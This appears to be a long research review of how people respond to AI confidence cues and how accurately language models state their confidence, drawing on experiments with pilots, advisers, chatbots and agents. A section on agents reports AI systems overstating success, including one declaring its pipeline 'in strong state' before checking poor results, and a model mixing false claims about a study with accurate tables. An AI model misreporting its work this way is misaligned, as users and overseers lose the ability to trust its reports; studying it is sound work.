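The pattern was unusually easy to learn, though. The distributions behind the confidence figures imply that answers marked 70% were right only about a quarter of the time and answers marked 80% about 95% of the time, so participants only had to find a cutoff between the two. It is harder to learn that answers marked 90% are right only 70% of the time, because most of them are right either way. If the true rate is 70%, a person would typically need to see the outcomes of about 20 such answers before the evidence favoured 70% over 90% by twenty to one.

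Another group saw a reversed cue, which was high when the AI was wrong and low when it was right. This cue was just as informative, but 44% of the group never learned to use it, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. People seem to correct much more readily for a cue that is shifted up or down than for one that is reversed.

People can miss even a simple shift in an AI's confidence. In the city-photograph experiments, only about a quarter of people with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem unprompted, and telling people about it hardly improved their decisions.

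### Five confident mistakes

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested how people respond to a confidence cue that is reliable, then briefly very unreliable, then reliable again. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10¢ on that judgement, and then saw the result. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

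In the control group, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right, and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this calibrated. The AI's confidence discriminated very well between right and wrong answers, but by the standard definition of calibration it was badly underconfident at high confidence levels, since every answer marked above 55% was right.

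A second group saw ten answers of this kind, then five wrong answers marked with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more of the first kind. Their bets averaged 5¢ and 78% of their judgements were correct, compared with 7¢ and 89% in the control group. After the five wrong answers, they earned 4.0¢ per question, while the control group earned 5.2¢ over the same stretch. Five right answers marked with very low confidence reduced earnings slightly less, to 4.2¢.

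Was this useful discounting or blanket distrust? A follow-up that varied the number of confident mistakes helps to separate them:

| Confident mistakes | Average bet after question 40 | Judgements correct after question 40 | Earnings per question after the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
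| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

By question 40, people who had seen five mistakes could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the control group, but they were still betting much less. If bet size was unrelated to whether the judgement was right, the control group would earn 6.8 × (0.92 − 0.08), or about 5.7¢ per question at this stage, and the five-mistake group about 4.2¢. If the five-mistake group had bet as much as the control group with no change in accuracy, it would have earned 5.4¢. So more than four fifths of the gap in earnings came from smaller bets rather than from misreading the cue.

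That is closer to blanket distrust than to discounting, but what participants distrusted was their own reading of the cue. They could also bet that the AI was wrong, so a small bet meant they were unsure whether it was right. Someone who is right nine times in ten should bet the full 10¢ every time. Their caution was understandable, since they couldn't know that the unreliable stretch had ended, but it cost them money for the rest of the session. The groups had only about 30 people each and the accuracy figures fluctuate, so the exact pattern deserves less weight than the lower bets, which appear in every row.

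Distrust also spread to the type of question where the cue had not been wrong. In another version, the confident mistakes came only in mathematics questions or only in trivia. Bets fell by an estimated 0.9¢ on the type with the mistakes and by 0.5¢ on the other type.

The study had no group without a cue, but a rough comparison is possible. Without confidence figures, people could do no better than judge every answer correct, and they would be right 70% of the time. Betting 7¢ each time would earn them an average of 2.8¢ per question. By that estimate, the cue still helped after five confident mistakes but added almost nothing after nine. Someone who bet 10¢ every time would average 4¢ without a cue, as much as the five-mistake group earned with one.

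### Why people like confident advisers

Research on human advisers suggests that people favor overconfident advisers until they learn how accurate those advisers have been. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Paul Price and Eric Stone asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers who gave the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, meaning that people take confidence as a sign of knowledge.

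The heuristic is partly reasonable. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) notes that extreme figures give sharper contrasts on yes-or-no questions, and that confidence and accuracy often go together. But not everyone uses the heuristic. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

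Sah and colleagues tested how people judge a confident adviser who turns out to be wrong. In their first study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs, with advice from someone who was either about 95% or about 30% confident. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants saw the true weight each time. Participants rated confident advisers who were right the most credible, at 4.0 on average, and confident advisers who were wrong the least credible, at 2.2. Unsure advisers who were wrong averaged 2.8.

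So overconfidence mainly damaged advisers' reputations. How far people moved their estimates towards the advice depended on the adviser's accuracy, and the adviser's confidence had no significant effect. Even when an adviser had a record of being wrong, people moved their estimates about halfway towards the advice.

In the second study, 377 people got this feedback free, got none, or could buy it. Those with no feedback moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser and 60% of the way towards an unsure one, whether or not the adviser was right. When feedback cost a lottery ticket, 53% of people with an unsure adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of people with a confident one. This seems to me the most worrying result for chatbots, because overconfidence makes people less likely to collect the evidence that would expose it.

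The advisers in these studies expressed roughly the same confidence throughout, so people could learn which advisers to trust but not which of their answers. The results are therefore about judging an adviser's credibility rather than correcting a graded confidence cue.

### Wrong figures for overall reliability

People also correct for some wrong statements about a whole system's reliability. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, told participants that an automated aid was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable; its true reliability was 75%. Participants then used the aid while doing a second task, over two days in one experiment and four in another.

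At first, everyone expected the reliability they had been told. After the first day, people told the aid was 90% reliable judged its reliability about correctly, but people told 60% were still underrating it after four days. The two groups used the aid about equally, so the 60% group probably didn't underrate it because they had seen less of what it could do. Perhaps people notice a failure more than they notice one more success.

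Use also differed little, so a wrong belief about reliability need not do much harm. But Barg-Walkow and Rogers tested only a single reliability figure for the whole system. They did not test whether people can correct a figure that changes from case to case, which takes much more evidence.

### What a pilot finds out and a chatbot user doesn't

A pilot who acts on a wrong diagnosis of ice finds out during the same approach, because the aircraft doesn't recover. When this happened, the pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study often immediately reversed their first response, especially if they could see the aid's confidence. Outside a simulator, though, a pilot may wait a long time before getting such clear feedback again.

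Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people mostly ask language models about things they don't already know, so they are badly placed to spot errors. Someone who asks a chatbot about a luggage limit will find out at the gate whether the answer was right, but many other answers never get such a test. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, a failed job application has many possible causes, and some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer.

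Their experiments show how much this matters. In one, 420 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then got advice on five of them. About half discussed the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer, and the rest saw only a one-line hint. On the first four questions the advice was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it was always wrong, and the question was the one that the student had answered most confidently and correctly. These are the shares of students in the conversation groups who gave up their correct answer:

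| | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students never saw the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

When people received feedback, they were less likely to be misled by a model with a bad record. Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference, and nearly half of the students abandoned something they knew in favor of the output of a model that had been wrong every time.

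People who noticed a problem also didn't always correct for it. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong model as wrong more often than the always-right one, but the two were about equally persuasive on the last question (89% and 90%). The students felt unsure about that question, which may be why a vague suspicion had so little effect.

Jones and colleagues tested wrong advice, not wrong confidence figures. Wrong confidence figures should be harder to detect, because a single correction can show that an answer was wrong, but it takes many outcomes to show that answers marked 90% are right only 70% of the time. The earlier estimate was 20 outcomes, so a user who learns the truth about one answer in ten would need to see 200 answers marked 90%.

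Users may also lose the doubts that would prompt them to check. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moves towards the AI's stated confidence, and can stay there after they stop using the AI. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct reduced this shift.

### When the meaning of the number changes

Even 200 answers are enough to learn what a 90% cue means only if its meaning stays the same. If answers marked 90% are correct 95% of the time on luggage limits but 45% of the time on visa rules, a user who asks about both equally often might learn that they are correct 70% of the time on average. At the 80% threshold from the opening example, this user would check both kinds of answer, although the luggage answers are accurate enough to accept.

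A new model version can cause the same problem overnight. If the developer fixes the overconfidence, so that answers marked 90% are right 90% of the time, a user who has learned to check those answers will keep spending €10 on each check, even though accepting the answer would cost €5 on average. The old correction now causes disuse, and the user will discover the change only slowly through checking.

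People don't reliably adjust to such changes even when they see every result. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people an aid for judging whether an image was mostly orange or mostly blue. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%, in steps of ten points. Participants saw the correct answer every time, yet their trust ratings didn't follow the aid's reliability in either direction. People who started with the reliable version trusted it more throughout, including when it had become no better than chance.

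These ratings measured trust in an aid with no confidence cue, so they don't show that people would also fail to track a changing cue. There is little direct evidence about this from ordinary chatbot use. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed language-model users at only one point in time and recommends research that follows users through repeated use and software updates. It also found that some people who said they checked a model's output completely had accepted its summaries uncritically. Jones and colleagues studied repeated use, but only over five conversations in a single session.

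## How language models state confidence and how far off they are

In 2026, researchers found some language models whose stated confidence was within a few percentage points of their accuracy, and others that overstated their accuracy by more than 70 points. The gap depends on the model, how hard the questions are, and how researchers obtain the confidence figure.

### Four ways to get a confidence figure

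A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A developer can therefore look for a confidence figure in those probabilities as well as in the text. Here are the main methods, applied to the reply "10 kilograms":

| Method | How it works | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model writes "90% sure" or "fairly sure" | anyone |
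| P(True) | A developer asks the model whether "10 kilograms" is true, and reads off the probability it gives to the word "true" | people with access to the probabilities |
| Token probability | A developer reads off the probability the model gave to "10" when it wrote the answer | people with access to the probabilities |
| Agreement across samples | Someone asks the same question many times and counts how often the answer is 10 | anyone with the patience |

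Chatbot users normally see only the confidence that a model states, which researchers call verbalized confidence. Outsiders often have no access to a model's internal probabilities, as Kumaran (2026) points out in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A user could ask the same question ten times and compare the answers, but a model can make the same mistake each time.

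The methods can give very different calibration errors for the same questions. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave expert-level chemistry questions to Meta's Llama 3 70B (2024), which got about 30% of them right. The expected calibration error was 51 points for stated confidence, 59 points for a method that combined three samples, and 29 points for token probabilities.

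Token probabilities also have problems. If a model has just written "therefore the answer should be C", it will probably give C a very high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, and it spoiled the comparison they had planned. The measured calibration error also depends on how it is calculated. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) calculated it for token probabilities in two common ways, and the results differed by 15 points on average.

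Kumaran compared how well token probabilities and stated percentages separate right answers from wrong ones. In four models that answered without written reasoning, the AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.80 for token probabilities and between 0.51 and 0.68 for stated percentages, where 0.5 is chance. Each of the four models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult academic exam, yet one of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B, stated 100% confidence on more than 98% of the questions.

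Results differed for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In four of the seven comparisons that Kumaran could make, their stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did. The confidence figure that users see is therefore not necessarily the worst one available for these models.

### Exam questions

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both among the most capable of their time. Across several sets of questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

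That nine-point gap is an average of errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they averaged 59% correct. On science trivia and school reading comprehension, where they scored much higher, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found much larger gaps in five small models (3 to 8 billion parameters). On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the models answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Token probabilities also overstated accuracy, but by much less. On easier tests, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probabilities.

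These results are a poor guide to the chatbots most people use, which run on much larger models. They matter for people who run small models on their own computers, and they show how far stated confidence can be from actual accuracy when a task is too hard for the model.

### The hard-easy effect

The hard-easy effect is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Psychologists first described it in people. It is hard to study with ordinary exams because a law test and a science quiz differ in much more than difficulty.

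Michael and colleagues therefore designed LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, then guesses the person's age at death. It also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real probability for any guess.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34% confidence on average, and the real probability was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 81%, and the real probability was 92%. On a straight line through those two points, stated confidence rises only about 5.6 points for every 10-point rise in the real probability, and the two are equal at about 66%. The models are overconfident below that point and underconfident above it.

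The effect may arise simply because stated confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, which would make it fall too little on hard questions and rise too little on easy ones. A less noisy signal should then show a weaker effect, which is what Michael and colleagues found. Stated and real probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94 in the five reasoning models and 0.48 in the other six. The average calibration error was 4 points for the reasoning models and 15 for the others.

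Confidence figures that clustered too closely around the average did no harm in the medical simulations described earlier, but readers can rely on that only if they know how accurate the adviser is on the kind of question they are asking. Someone who moves from easy questions to hard ones may not know that accuracy has dropped, and the stated confidence may not show it.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, for example, Sánchez (2026) tested current frontier models (the most capable available) on reading values off charts and answering questions about a set of financial documents. The document questions often required combining facts from several files.

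| Model | Charts: stated | Charts: right | Documents: stated | Documents: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 98% | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89% | 97% | 92% | 89% |

GPT-5.6-sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on the charts only because it was nearly always right about them. It made about six times as many mistakes on the documents, but its confidence stayed at 98%. Adding irrelevant documents to search through lowered its accuracy further, to 79%, and its average confidence was still 98%.

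### What the newest models add

Fable 5 was better calibrated on the documents, and its confidence figures were also more informative. With only the relevant documents present, its answers marked 90% or higher were right 95% of the time, and those marked in the eighties were right 65% of the time. Grouping its answers into the four confidence bands that Sánchez reports gives an AUROC of about 0.72. GPT-5.6-sol's answers were all in the top band, so the same calculation gives 0.5, though differences within the band might raise it a little.

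Each model answered only 41 document questions, three times each. The automatic grader also marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as a date written in a different style, so the true overconfidence is probably smaller than the table shows.

Some recent models are underconfident. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including mental arithmetic, spatial puzzles, and the exact wording of famous books. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

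Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83% of the questions right. Giving 83% confidence on every question would have produced a Brier score of about 0.143, which is worse than the model's own score, so its varying confidence carried information. The test made this easier than usual because a model can improve its score a lot by giving high confidence to sums it can work out and low confidence to facts it can't know, such as the colour of a kiosk.

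New models were not always well calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation, scored 0.367. Picking answers at random and stating 25% confidence each time would have scored 0.188, and five of the 15 models did worse.

The largest gap between a recent frontier model's stated confidence and its success rate comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving. The model gave each problem a probability of success, then spent up to three weeks on them. The researchers removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, which left 87. The model's average forecast for these was 62%, and it solved 10% of them.

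| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0% |

Solving nine open problems is remarkable, but the forecasts were very inaccurate as probabilities. They were more useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. Four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more were solved, compared with five of the other 70.

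The evidence on ranking is weaker than the evidence of overconfidence. With only nine successes, a standard approximation gives an AUROC between about 0.5 and 0.9, and some of the nine shared a method of proof. The model also chose the problems itself, and selecting the cases that look most promising tends to favor those whose chances have been overestimated. Its forecasts might therefore be less inflated on problems that someone else chose.

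### Why the figures run high

One likely cause is post-training. A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, partly by rewarding the kinds of reply people prefer.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, before and after post-training. Post-training made the models slightly more accurate but raised the average calibration error of their token probabilities from about 6 points to 19. Putting the question in the chat format that users see raised the error to 22 points.

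Human preferences may be part of the reason. Developers often train a separate reward model to imitate people's ratings, then use it to score the language model's replies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, which found that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies whether or not they are right, so a language model trained on those scores would learn to sound confident.

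Another proposed cause is grading that rewards guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. This explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't directly explain why they attach a high percentage to the guess. A more relevant factor there is that such tests ignore the percentage. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the same guess would average 0.81 if the model said it was 95% sure and 0.09 if it said 10%.

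Neither explanation accounts for everything. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the base models to state a percentage, their average calibration error was already about 39 points, compared with 61 after post-training in the chat format. These errors are so large partly because the models had to rate all four options for each question, three of which were wrong. So models seem to inflate the percentages they state even before anyone trains them on human preferences, and post-training makes the problem worse.

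In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the inflated confidence inside two models with about 3 billion parameters. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence and replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the right one. They then used the cases where this lowered the model's confidence to trace which parts of the network were raising it.

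A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, produced most of the overconfidence. Many of the same components turned up on all three sets of questions. Adjusting the top ten while the model was stating its confidence cut the calibration error on one set from 49 points to 11 in one model, and from 57 to 6 in the other. A similar adjustment also worked in a model with 7 billion parameters, but nobody knows yet whether overconfidence in frontier models comes from so few components.

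Oddly, confidence falls when the right answer appears, possibly because the model wouldn't have produced that answer itself. If so, these components may reflect how strongly the model favours an answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

### Confidence or commitment?

Two other experiments support the same conclusion. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the six models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They presented the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with phrases such as "somewhat high".

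When models stated their confidence as a percentage, the effect was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested. Every option was presented in turn as the model's "own" reply, so the models also rated answers they might never have chosen. The label alone was enough to raise a model's confidence in an answer, but the size of the effect may differ for answers a model really gave.

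Kumaran tested the link between stated confidence and commitment more directly. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and had to choose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. This suggests that stated confidence is not mainly an estimate of correctness, since such an estimate should predict both about equally well. Token probabilities predicted both almost equally well.

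That gap alone proves little, because if a model withholds every answer below some confidence level, its confidence will predict that choice very well even if it is purely an estimate of correctness. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but it was no better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right (0.49).

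The argument depends on token probabilities capturing most of the model's evidence about whether its answer is correct. That assumption is reasonable for models that answer immediately, but less so for reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over many steps. The 0.16 gap appeared in both kinds of model, but its interpretation is more secure for those that answer immediately.

A model's confidence can still affect its behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) let GPT-4o decline to answer and warned it that some questions might have no right answer. GPT-4o declined more often on questions where its confidence, as measured by adjusted token probabilities, had been lower.

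They also changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, to imitate high or low confidence. The model declined 7% of questions with the strongest push towards high confidence and 67% with the strongest push towards low confidence. This is good evidence that low internal confidence causes a model to decline more questions, at least for Gemma 3 27B.

But a confidence signal can control a model's behaviour without being very accurate. GPT-4o got 64% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it declined more than half and got only 69% of the rest right. Assuming it would have given the same answers in both cases, about 60% of the answers it withheld would have been right. So "90% sure" may mean something closer to "the model would stand by this answer" than to "nine in ten such answers are right".

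### Agents that report success

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing and running code. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their probability of success before, during and after their work. Some agents that succeeded only 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success.

Estimates made before the work began tended to discriminate between success and failure better than a standard review of the finished work, although the difference wasn't always significant. This is surprising, because the review can draw on everything the agent did. One possible explanation is that producing a solution makes a model more inclined to endorse it, as in the experiments on ownership and commitment. Telling the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration, which is consistent with this explanation.

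Many agents don't state their confidence as a number, so the user has to judge from their progress reports. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real AI research problems, gives several examples from one attempt to improve a training method. The agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the standard method it was trying to beat. It made such remarks after changing the code or starting a new job, before checking any results. The examples can't show how often this happens, but the same pattern appeared in many other runs.

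A single report can also mix reliable and unreliable claims. Sánchez describes a session in which Fable 5, which was helping with the paper, produced accurate tables of results and three false statements about how the study worked, with no difference in tone between them. One case can't establish how common the problem is, but it shows why one confidence figure for a whole report might not help much, since the user needs to know which claims to check.

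### A cue made of words

A cockpit system can calculate its confidence from the aircraft's data by a fixed procedure. The same data always give the same figure, so engineers can compare the figures with outcomes and make a single correction that applies to all pilots. A language model generates its stated confidence as text, in the same way it generates the answer.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model has learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they ...". This is a slight overstatement, since stated confidence usually ranks right answers above wrong ones at better than chance. But models do seem to have picked up some habits from people. In LifeEval, 91% of the percentages from models without reasoning were multiples of five, as people's estimates often are.

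Because the cue is text, wording and context can change it while the answer stays the same. Xu and colleagues told three models from 2024 to play different roles and estimate how many questions they could get right. The models gave higher estimates as an "expert" than as a "layman", although their accuracy was similar in both roles. The role's race, gender and age also shifted the estimates in ways that matched common stereotypes.

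The form of the request can also matter. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked their five small models for a percentage instead of a decimal, overconfidence changed by less than 10 points in four models and by more in the fifth. With one paraphrase of the questions, Mistral 7B almost never gave a readable confidence figure on three of the five tests, though it usually did with other wordings.

A developer who checks a model's calibration with one set of instructions can't assume the result will hold for every conversation. If a traveller adds "answer as an airline expert" to the luggage question, the model might still answer ten kilograms but state a higher confidence percentage.

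## What stated confidence does to people who use language models

A pilot without a confidence cue sees only a diagnosis, such as "tailplane ice". A chatbot user usually also gets several fluent sentences supporting the answer, and people tend to take those sentences as a sign that the answer is right. Even without a confidence cue, chatbot users therefore often start with too favourable an impression of the answer, and any stated confidence has to compete with that impression.

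### What people infer from fluent prose

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 90 people five pairs of cars and asked them to find out which car in each pair had more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the rest used a search tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On the four easy pairs, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and people using the language model took about half as long.

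The fifth pair included a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong. On that pair, 93% of the search-engine group chose correctly, compared with 47% of the language-model group. Nobody who received a wrong answer went back to check a particular car or measurement. Afterwards, the two groups rated their results as about equally reliable.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers while 77 people used it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. People who let more errors through tended to copy whole blocks of text and to accept false information after hesitating and asking a follow-up question. Everyone saw the same assured style, so the study can't show how much of this behaviour the style caused.

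In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read a question and a model's answer with its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They didn't see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of internal confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

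| Model | Measure | Token probabilities | People, default wording | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

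With the default wording, people generally overestimated how often the models were right. They were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' token probabilities separated the two fairly well.

Longer explanations made this worse. Another 179 people saw answers with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. They trusted answers more when the explanation was longer. But their AUROC averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, so the extra text increased trust without helping them spot mistakes.

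### Wording that matches the model's confidence

The same 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and they adjusted their estimates accordingly. Steyvers and colleagues then worked out what would happen if the wording followed the model's token probabilities. For GPT-3.5, for example, "I am not sure" would go with any answer with a probability below about 65%, and "I am sure" with any answer above 75%. Matched wording reduced people's calibration error and improved their discrimination for all three models (last column of the table).

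Nobody used a chatbot that worked this way. The researchers kept the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence and discarded the others. They also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on those same ratings, which exaggerates the benefit. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all the cut-offs they tried gives a calibration error of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.65, so a little over half the improvement remains. Some of the answers were also shorter than the default answers, which could have reduced trust by itself, but a follow-up with 81 people that didn't vary the length gave similar results.

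In the exam experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves, but matched wording did not make their choices more accurate. They had no better answer to switch to. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. For someone who knows so little about the subject, an answer with a 45% chance of being right is still worth accepting.

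They couldn't look anything up either, so their only alternative to accepting the answer was a poor guess. A traveller who can check the airline's website has a much better alternative, so the same improvement in belief could help them a lot more.

The cue in this study was fairly accurate, and the default explanations served as a no-cue condition. But the cue came from token probabilities, and a chatbot that used its verbalized confidence to choose between "sure" and "not sure" might do much worse.

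### Doubt assigned at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on people who could check the answers. The 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search tool, which was right on four of the eight questions. In two of those groups, half of the tool's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

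| | No AI | AI, no hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Reported their own internet search | 93% | 19% | 27% | 23% |
| Minutes per question | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

First-person hedges significantly improved accuracy compared with the same answers without hedges. General hedges had a smaller, non-significant effect. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of hedge wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear".

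Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so right answers were as likely to be hedged as wrong ones. The cue therefore had no discrimination, but it still beat the no-cue baseline by nine points.

The gain must therefore have come from general caution. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers apparently made people warier of all of them, and the results for individual answers support this. People in the first-person group were right on about 76% of questions where the AI hedged and 74% where it didn't. (These estimates come from a separate statistical model, which is why both are slightly above the group's 73%.) Even on answers without a hedge, they kept most of their improvement over the no-hedge group.

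Hedging helped because people otherwise trusted the tool far too much. Without hedges, they agreed with 81% of its answers, although only half were right. Random hedges could help only by reducing that excessive trust. Telling people at the start that the tool is right about half the time might have worked just as well, but no group was told this.

Participants didn't realise the hedges were random. Of the 186 people who saw them, 102 explained them by saying the system couldn't answer that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A real chatbot that hedged at random would mislead its users about which questions it could answer, and they would have no easy way to find out.

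The benefit of hedging in this experiment also depends on the baseline. People did better with the hedged AI than with the unhedged one, but people with no AI did at least as well as either group with hedges and finished faster. Almost everyone without the AI searched the internet, while most people with it did not.

### Which words to highlight

An answer can contain ten correct statements and one mistake, so some researchers mark the doubtful words instead of the whole answer. A simple method is to highlight words that the model gave a low probability when it wrote them.

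In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers correct code written by Codex, an early OpenAI model. The study compared plain code, code with the least probable tokens highlighted, and code with the tokens a programmer was most likely to change highlighted. Highlighting improbable tokens gave no benefit over plain code. Highlighting likely edits led to faster work and more targeted corrections.

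Token probabilities failed because they don't measure whether code is wrong. A model can name a function in dozens of acceptable ways, so any one name has a low probability even if it is fine. In one of the paper's examples, the low-probability highlight falls on a harmless function name, while the mistake is a "1" that should be "−1". Du and colleagues found the same problem with detector statistics.

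The successful cue was unusually good, though, because it was close to an answer key. Vasconcelos and colleagues had first asked nine other programmers to fix the same pieces of code, six to each piece, and then highlighted the tokens those programmers had changed. The result shows that people can use an accurate cue of this kind, but a tool developer would have to predict the edits for code that nobody has corrected yet.

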